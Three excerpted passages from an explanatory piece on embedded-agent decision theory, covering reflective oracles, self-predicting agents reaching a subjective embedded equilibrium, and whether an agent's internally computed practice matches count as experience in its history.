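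Earlier researchers avoided this circularity with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues extend that approach to agents that predict themselves. They also prove that some predictor can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use it too. When agents meet the condition, their play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is approximately the best one given its beliefs, including those about how its own choices correlate with other agents' choices.

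This history has more of the five properties than the others. It is ordered, and it contains the agent's own moves and whatever it observed of other players' moves. The agent also cares about future rewards and can predict how others will learn from what it does, so it has a reason to reciprocate. But the history is specific to each agent, so two agents that observe different things can have different histories.

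It also leaves out thinking. A small match that the agent computes internally is neither an action nor a percept, so it adds nothing to the history. The theory can treat the ten thousand small matches as experience only if we count running each one as an action and seeing the result as a percept, which brings back the private log of Turing reinforcement learning. Otherwise the two programs begin the one-hour match with an empty history. They have no earlier rounds from which to learn how alike they are, so whether $w$ is above 3/7 depends entirely on their initial beliefs.
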